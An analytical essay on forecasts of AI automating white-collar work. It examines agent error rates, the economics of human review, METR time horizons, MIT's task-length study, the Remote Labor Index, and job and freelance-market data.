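Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and a well-known AI optimist, was one of the few who foresaw the past year's results in mathematics. Marcus, a well-known sceptic, had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

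Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favors his own view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. The clear misses were again too low, but they were small compared with those in Todd's table, and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting to 2054.

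Most of the forecasts that turned out too cautious were about test scores, revenue and mathematical results. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. Amodei's forecast for the whole industry, Cognition's for software engineers and Hinton's for radiologists were too bold, and all three predicted that AI would take over an activity throughout a profession. People remember these three partly because they failed, so they are a biased sample. But the strong form is the same kind of forecast, and it covers nearly every profession at once.

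By Todd's rule of thumb, "six months" from a company leader means six to 18, so Shumer's "one to five years" means something like one to 15. Only the early end of that range would satisfy the strong form. The rule may also be too generous to longer forecasts about law or design, because it comes from short ones, mostly in fields where progress was easy to measure.

### Errors over many steps

Compounding errors give some support to the idea that the last part of a job is hard to automate. Suppose an agent closes a company's monthly accounts in 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. An accountant who watched the more accurate agent do a few steps would think it almost perfect, yet it would get the accounts wrong about two months a year.

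If a second agent checks each step and catches half the errors, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the chance that all 20 steps succeed rises from about 82% to about 90%. With the checker, a 40-step job would succeed about 82% of the time, the same as a 20-step job without it.

Another checker that caught half of the remaining errors would raise the chance of getting all 20 steps right to 95%. It would add nothing if it missed the same errors as the first, and models tend to make the same mistakes. To get the accounts right 99% of the time, the agent and its checkers together could let through at most one error in 2,000 steps.

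The calculation leaves out an agent's ability to notice and correct many of its errors, which makes success more likely. It also leaves out the chance that the agent misunderstands what the client wants, in which case it can do all 20 steps correctly and still deliver the wrong thing.

The agent should also be compared with a person, who makes mistakes too. A bookkeeper who made a mistake at one step in 200 would do no better than the agent with its checker. Companies have managed such mistakes for centuries with reconciliations, audits and second signatures, and they can apply the same controls to an agent.

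### What imperfect automation saves

When checking takes little time, an unreliable agent saves time even if a person redoes the failed work from the beginning, and it saves more if the person can repair it. Suppose an analyst has a four-hour task, reviewing the agent's version takes half an hour, and half the versions need three hours of repair. On average she spends 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 hours, half the original time. The repairs would have to take seven hours each to eliminate the saving.

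The agent in this example is far from complete automation, yet it would let five people do a fixed amount of work that now takes ten. Someone who dismisses the sales claim because the agent fails half the time overlooks most of the agent's effect. The example illustrates the weak form, which doesn't depend on Shumer's dates.

Repairs can also take longer than doing the task. Answer.AI's team spent several hours on repairs that produced nothing, while a rewrite took 90 minutes. The analyst saves time only if she can tell quickly that a draft is beyond repair and start again.

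Recent survey data suggest that review and repair use up much of the gain. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports a survey by Atlassian, which makes software for managing programming projects. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The drop is odd because agents improved during that year. Developers may have given them harder tasks, or realized that their earlier estimates were too high, an error that METR's trial showed can be large.

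If the agent in the example improved until it succeeded 90% of the time, the analyst would spend 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 hours per task. At 100% she would still spend half an hour reviewing its work. She would be eight times as productive as she was without it, but the work would involve a person until somebody decided to stop reviewing it. That decision depends on how good the agent is and on who bears the consequences of a mistake.

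### Why companies keep a person involved

Kahn writes that a professional's wrong decision can lead to sanctions, lawsuits, the loss of a licence or of insurance, and sometimes injuries or deaths. Ewerlöf's objection that nobody can fine or imprison an AI applies here too, because somebody at the firm has to take responsibility for these consequences.

Liability alone would keep human reviewers only while their reviews save more than they cost. Suppose that a mistake in a contract costs a firm $200,000, that the AI makes one in every 500 contracts, and that a lawyer who charges $150 to review a contract catches half of them. The expected loss is $400 per contract, so her review saves $200, which is more than her fee. If the AI improves to one mistake in 2,000 contracts, the review saves only $50, and a firm that considers only money will drop it, perhaps buying insurance instead. Firms would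 drop review sooner for routine contracts than for the sale of a company, where a mistake can cost a thousand times as much.

Regulation can delay automation longer, because a bank or hospital can't pay to avoid a rule that a qualified person must approve something. Kahn says that large companies in banking, finance, law and health care want firm guarantees and a way to monitor and audit what agents do before automating fully, and in February he called the systems for doing this primitive. Many also can't yet give an agent access to the data and programs it would need. Companies are working on these practical obstacles, which will probably ease at different speeds in different countries and professions. They make the strong form of the claim less likely to come true on time, even if the models are good enough.

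Human review does not guarantee good work, however. Kahn argues that reviewers become complacent as errors become rarer, and that AI's errors are hard to spot because they appear in polished work and differ from the mistakes people make. Suppose a model makes a serious error in ten of every 100 reports, and an alert reviewer catches nine. Its successor makes one in only two, but the reviewer, now used to good reports, skims them and catches one. In both cases one bad report in 100 reaches the client, even though the second model makes a fifth as many errors.

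The volume of work makes this worse. Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September, about six times as many as in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 87% of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests, so they tend to give reviewers more to read.

Employers can fight complacency by planting errors in the work and measuring how many the reviewers find, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. A firm that ran this test might discover that its reviewers catch very little. It could then give them fewer reports and more time, or decide that the review was a formality and abandon it.

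## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Some people expect the gains in coding to reach other fields on a similar schedule, and others think coding is a special case. Most evidence about automation is ambiguous. For example, a firm that stops reviewing AI's work may have found that the work is reliable, or only that its reviewers weren't catching anything. Both groups can explain rising benchmark scores. Other observations could tell the two views apart, because the groups expect different results.

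### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that people most often extrapolate is the growth of METR's time horizons, which Shumer used for his timetable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks in its suite, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

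chance of success = σ(a − b × log₁₀(T))

Here T is the time the task takes a person, in hours, and σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses in its index. A program finds the a and b that best fit the curve to the results. Because of the logarithm, the step from one hour to ten counts as much as the step from ten to 100. The 50% time horizon is the T at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

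If a model's horizon is five hours and b is 1.08, the value that fits METR's original data, the model has a 75% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 50-hour task. These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

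METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizons have doubled at fairly regular intervals, so extrapolating means assuming that the doubling continues. The rate of doubling is less certain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability and checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, so the long-run average rate would probably have underestimated recent progress.

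*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest measurements, from 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Shumer started from nearly five hours in November 2025, and his seven-month doubling time would have given about 16 hours a year later, well short of a 40-hour week. If the newer rate continued for another year, models could complete tasks of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

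### What the horizons leave out

Until the November update, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few hard tasks. The new suite adds tasks that should take people far longer, but because skilled people's time is expensive, METR relies more on estimates of how long the longest ones take.

The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, like new employees or freelancers. Someone who has maintained the software for years might do a 40-hour task in ten hours. METR also chooses tasks that can be scored automatically, and it found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole.

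Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement could therefore move a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while moving it from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. A doubling in the short range therefore reflected less progress than a doubling does now.

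METR finds similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. These differences could still be consistent with the extrapolation. If a field's horizon is a hundredth of coding's and doubles just as fast, it needs between six and seven doublings to reach coding's present level, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each. A field a thousand times behind would need about three years.

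Those figures rest on the assumption that length determines difficulty outside coding as well. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that models' success did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Models could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

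A time horizon is meaningless when a model's pass rate doesn't change with project length. A model that passes 41% of projects of every length has no 50% horizon, because there is no length at which it passes half. If its pass rate rose to 51% at every length, its 50% horizon would become infinite, although the rate had risen by only 10 percentage points. The Center for AI Safety therefore reports the automation rate. Its check covered models up to Fable 5, and pass rates may not stay flat as models improve.

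### Crashing waves and rising tides

If AI succeeds almost always on short tasks and almost never on long ones, each new model will suddenly master tasks that the last one couldn't do. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, call this pattern "crashing waves". In the opposite pattern, "rising tides", success depends little on task length and improves gradually on tasks of every kind. According to MIT FutureTech's April announcement of the work, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the difference matters because AI could take workers by surprise if it went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years across the economy.

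*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. It included only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. People with experience of the work gave the models' answers over 60,000 ratings. A rating of 7 out of 9 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

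Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by autumn 2025. The chance of success was only six or seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. The slope of METR's curve, b, is 0.27 for these tasks, compared with the 1.08 that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data.

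The difference in slope changes what a doubling means. In the MIT data, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's. But where length hardly matters, a small gain in success is enough to double it. The formula shows how small the gain is:

| | METR's tasks | MIT's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of task length | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
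| Slope (b) | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Success a year later on a task with 50% success now | about 75% | about 59% |
| Time to rise from 20% to 80% | about 2.6 years | about 7.7 years |

METR's figure probably understates the slope, because it pools many models and a single model's curve is likely to be steeper. Mertens and colleagues considered whether errors in the task times could have flattened their own curve, but a typical estimate would have had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which is implausible. They think the kind of task is a likelier explanation, since most of METR's tasks have definite right answers and most of theirs don't.

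If other fields follow the wave pattern, a low score today doesn't mean that accountants or film editors have long before their work can be automated, because models could go from failing most tasks to passing most within a few years. If they follow the tide pattern, every field that works mainly with text is exposed, but each will change gradually. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will complete 88% to 97% of the tasks acceptably, and 78% to 91% of them better than an average worker would. They consider this the fast end of the likely range, because it assumes that progress continues at its recent rate. This outcome would satisfy the weak form but not the strong form, because at least 9% of answers would still be no better than an average worker's four years after coding agents began to work well.

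The MIT results also show almost no lead for computing. Models passed 55.6% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, the same share as in business and finance and slightly less than in arts and design (57.4%). Legal work was lowest at 49.8%. The computing tasks were long, averaging 20 hours, but the models had to reply in no more than 700 words and couldn't open files or run tests. That suggests models lead in coding because they can repeatedly check and correct their work, not because they know more about programming than about finance. Fields without such a check would then improve at the general pace of progress across tasks.

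### A projection for freelance work

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen faster than either pattern would suggest, from 2.5% to about 16% in the roughly eight months to July 2026. Those two results were enough for a rough forecast.

A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100%, so it is better to use odds. At 2.5%, an agent passes one project for every 39 it fails, and at 16% it passes one for every 5.25. The odds grew 7.4-fold in eight months, or about 28% a month. If they keep growing at that rate, their natural logarithm, called the log-odds, rises by the same amount each month:

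- log-odds at 2.5%: ln(0.025 / 0.975) = −3.66
- log-odds at 16%: ln(0.16 / 0.84) = −1.66
- rise per month: 2.0 / 8 = 0.25

The line reaches a score of 50% (log-odds of 0) after 6.6 months, around January 2027, and 90% (log-odds of 2.2) after 15.4 months, around October 2027.

Any two points lie on a straight line, so they can't show whether progress is steady. The later agents also had far more time and better equipment than the early agents. If the early agents would have scored 5% with the better equipment, the log-odds rose by only 0.16 a month, and the line would reach 50% in May 2027 and 90% in mid-2028. Developers can switch from giving agents an hour to giving them a day only once, so part of the gain won't repeat.

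The projection has since passed one test. It gives about 38% for mid-November, the slower line gives 28%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same month, so the match depends on a single model, and that model's maker published the score. A line from the first result to Fable 5.2's would reach 50% around the new year and 90% around September 2027.

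The projection from July gives a score of about 65% for the start of April 2027. It is wrong if no model has passed 50% by then, with human judges and a similar harness, or if a model has scored 85%. With only 240 projects, a score near 50% is uncertain by about six points either way. Scores close to the projection would be hard to explain for someone who believes AI advances quickly only where a program can check the result, because people judge this index and the automated judge failed. Such scores wouldn't establish the strong form, since the index leaves out conversations with clients.

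### Six tests

Each of these observations should come out differently depending on which view is right:

| Observation | If gains spread on coding's schedule | If coding is a special case |
|---|---|---|
| Fields without a cheap grader | Human judges see large gains within a few years of coding | Progress stalls once the obvious faults are gone |
| Lag behind coding | Stays the same or shrinks | Widens |
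| Tasks unlike any in training | Models do well at the first attempt | Scores start low and rise only after targeted training |
| Acceptance without repair | Clients use most work as delivered | Repair takes up much of the time saved |
| Human review | Firms drop it and errors don't rise | Firms keep it, or drop it and bring it back |
| Jobs and freelance demand | Fall in programming first, then field by field | Fall in programming and routine work only |

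METR's November update bears directly on fields without a grader, because it includes tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results favour the special-case view, while the freelance index favours the other. One difference is that a client who wants a ring redrawn has already decided what to ask for, whereas designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring. If models designed a few useful evaluations in METR's next update, that would be stronger evidence that automation will spread than another doubling of the coding horizon.

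Researchers can measure the lag by recording when each field reaches a fixed standard. Suppose coding agents met a client's standard half the time in 2025 and 80% of the time in 2026. If legal agents reach those rates in 2027 and 2028, law has stayed two years behind. If they reach 50% in 2027 and 80% in 2030, the lag has grown from two years to four. The MIT data suggest a steady lag, since newer models brought broadly similar gains in most groups of occupations. But those models were released in 2024 and 2025, before coding agents worked well, so the data may not show any widening since then. A steady lag could also occur in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where companies pay for each field's gains separately.

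It is hard to keep test tasks unfamiliar to models, because companies can train on a published test or on similar tasks. A fair trial uses only models that were finished before the test came out. GDPx comes close to such a trial. GPT-6.2 Astra raised the record from 12% to 19.3% within four weeks of GDPx's launch. OpenAI is unlikely to have had time to train a model on those tasks, so this was probably a real gain in professional work. However, OpenAI may have trained the model on similar tasks, and it still failed about four in five.

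How often AI work is accepted without repair depends on the standard applied. The raters in the MIT study would have used most short written answers as they were, while Hong found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a Guardian report that listings for people to clean up AI output are up 87%. Listings could rise this much even if the work were improving. If the amount of AI-made material tripled in the same period, the cleanup needed per item fell by more than a third. Hours of repair per finished piece would be a better measure, and firms could record them easily.

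Human review of AI work is the hardest of these signs to interpret. Where the law requires a professional's signature, a reviewer will stay however good the AI becomes, so unregulated work such as market research, translation and advertising copy is more informative. If firms stop reviewing translations and customers complain no more than before, the review had become unnecessary, but if complaints rise and firms hire reviewers again, they stopped too early. Insurers have a financial reason to judge the risk correctly, so a professional insurer charging a firm the same premium for reviewed and unreviewed work would be stronger evidence than a survey of managers.

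### Jobs and freelance demand

Employment data seem more decisive than benchmarks because employers spend their own money. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while in the whole economy it barely changed.

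The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, but even later that year the best model solved only about 2% of the tasks on SWE-bench, and agents that could complete long tasks arrived only in late 2025. The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend too. If annual white-collar job growth had been two-thirds of a percentage point below its pre-pandemic rate from 2019 to 2026, for any reason, that would have produced the whole gap.

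Surveys of employed people leave out anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another, as well as graduates who never got one. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports one such poll, of 1,250 employed Americans, covering 2023 to 2026. About 3% had lost a job because of AI, 6% had got a job that AI created, and 9% had got a promotion connected with it.

Freelance markets should react sooner, because clients who no longer need a freelancer don't post a job. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count of over 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% across the platform. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

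These falls don't follow the order that the extrapolation would predict, because writing, which has no automatic grader, fell further than IT. This may be because models could write a passable product description years before they could maintain a program. If so, the order depends on how good the work needs to be as well as on how easily a program can check it. The fall across the whole platform could also mean that clients moved elsewhere or had less money to spend.

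An academic study of the same market found a smaller effect. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, ratings and work history also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting which freelancer a client would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. If clients care less about who does the work because AI has narrowed the differences between freelancers, fees would probably fall before the number of freelancers does.

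OpenAI and Upwork found larger budgets for projects involving AI, which suggests the opposite for some work. Clients were also combining skills in new ways. But Huxiu reports that while contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, average earnings per contract fell 13%.

Even accurate job figures couldn't settle the question yet, because employment can hold up after AI has learned the tasks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons, including the need for accountability, the extra demand that lower prices can create, and customers who may prefer to deal with a person. Employment can also fall while AI is still mediocre, if managers cut hiring because they expect better models. Comparing occupations over several years would give more useful evidence. If hiring fell first for programmers, then for accountants and designers, and finally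 for lawyers, each time soon after AI began to meet the professional standard in that field, interest rates would be an unlikely explanation.

### Two forecasts with dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the earliest forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, released on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that something close to the strong form will happen before 2028, with AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

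*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a poll that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

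Some of the difference comes from the definitions used. AI that beat top experts at 95% of all intellectual tasks might satisfy one definition, but a single occupation that was hard to automate would delay meeting the other. The panel also answered before the year's main results in mathematics and before METR's study of Anthropic. Superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress on most questions, though those questions were mainly about benchmarks and revenue, where progress was fast.

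METR's study had the most influence on Lifland and colleagues. From its estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, they work out that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August even the most aggressive of their forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of this by November. They then calculated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

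| What they assume continues | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent improvement in models' research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| The growth in automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| The growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their earlier model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they depend heavily on evidence from one company. If AI caused the same share of the smaller, 1.4-fold gain that METR found across all developers, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3, which would be much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues would therefore learn more from a second assessment, at another laboratory or with less redaction, than from another Anthropic benchmark record.

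AI Futures Project has already changed its mind several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying on time horizons alone. They could not say what horizon would let a company do without human engineers, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, how much faster AI makes engineers. An uplift of 1.5 means engineers work 50% faster, and the group assumes this percentage gain doubles at regular intervals.

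In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure that later data raised to 75%. Yet they now think that AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of that scenario. Both can be true if the speed-up is very recent, but the measured quantities should then start to catch up in the first half of 2027. If they don't, METR's estimate was probably too high, or the extra speed went into abilities that those measures don't capture.

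The panel's milestone depends most on the occupation that is slowest to automate, so proofs and faster code should move its date much less than evidence that AI can do the work of a senior lawyer or a creative director without supervision. A stalled freelance index would support the panel's later date, as would another year in which METR's researchers found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

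Lifland and colleagues' forecast can be proved wrong much sooner, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and they want companies and governments to slow it. If a law or an agreement delays the most advanced models in 2027, a missed date will be weak evidence against the forecast.
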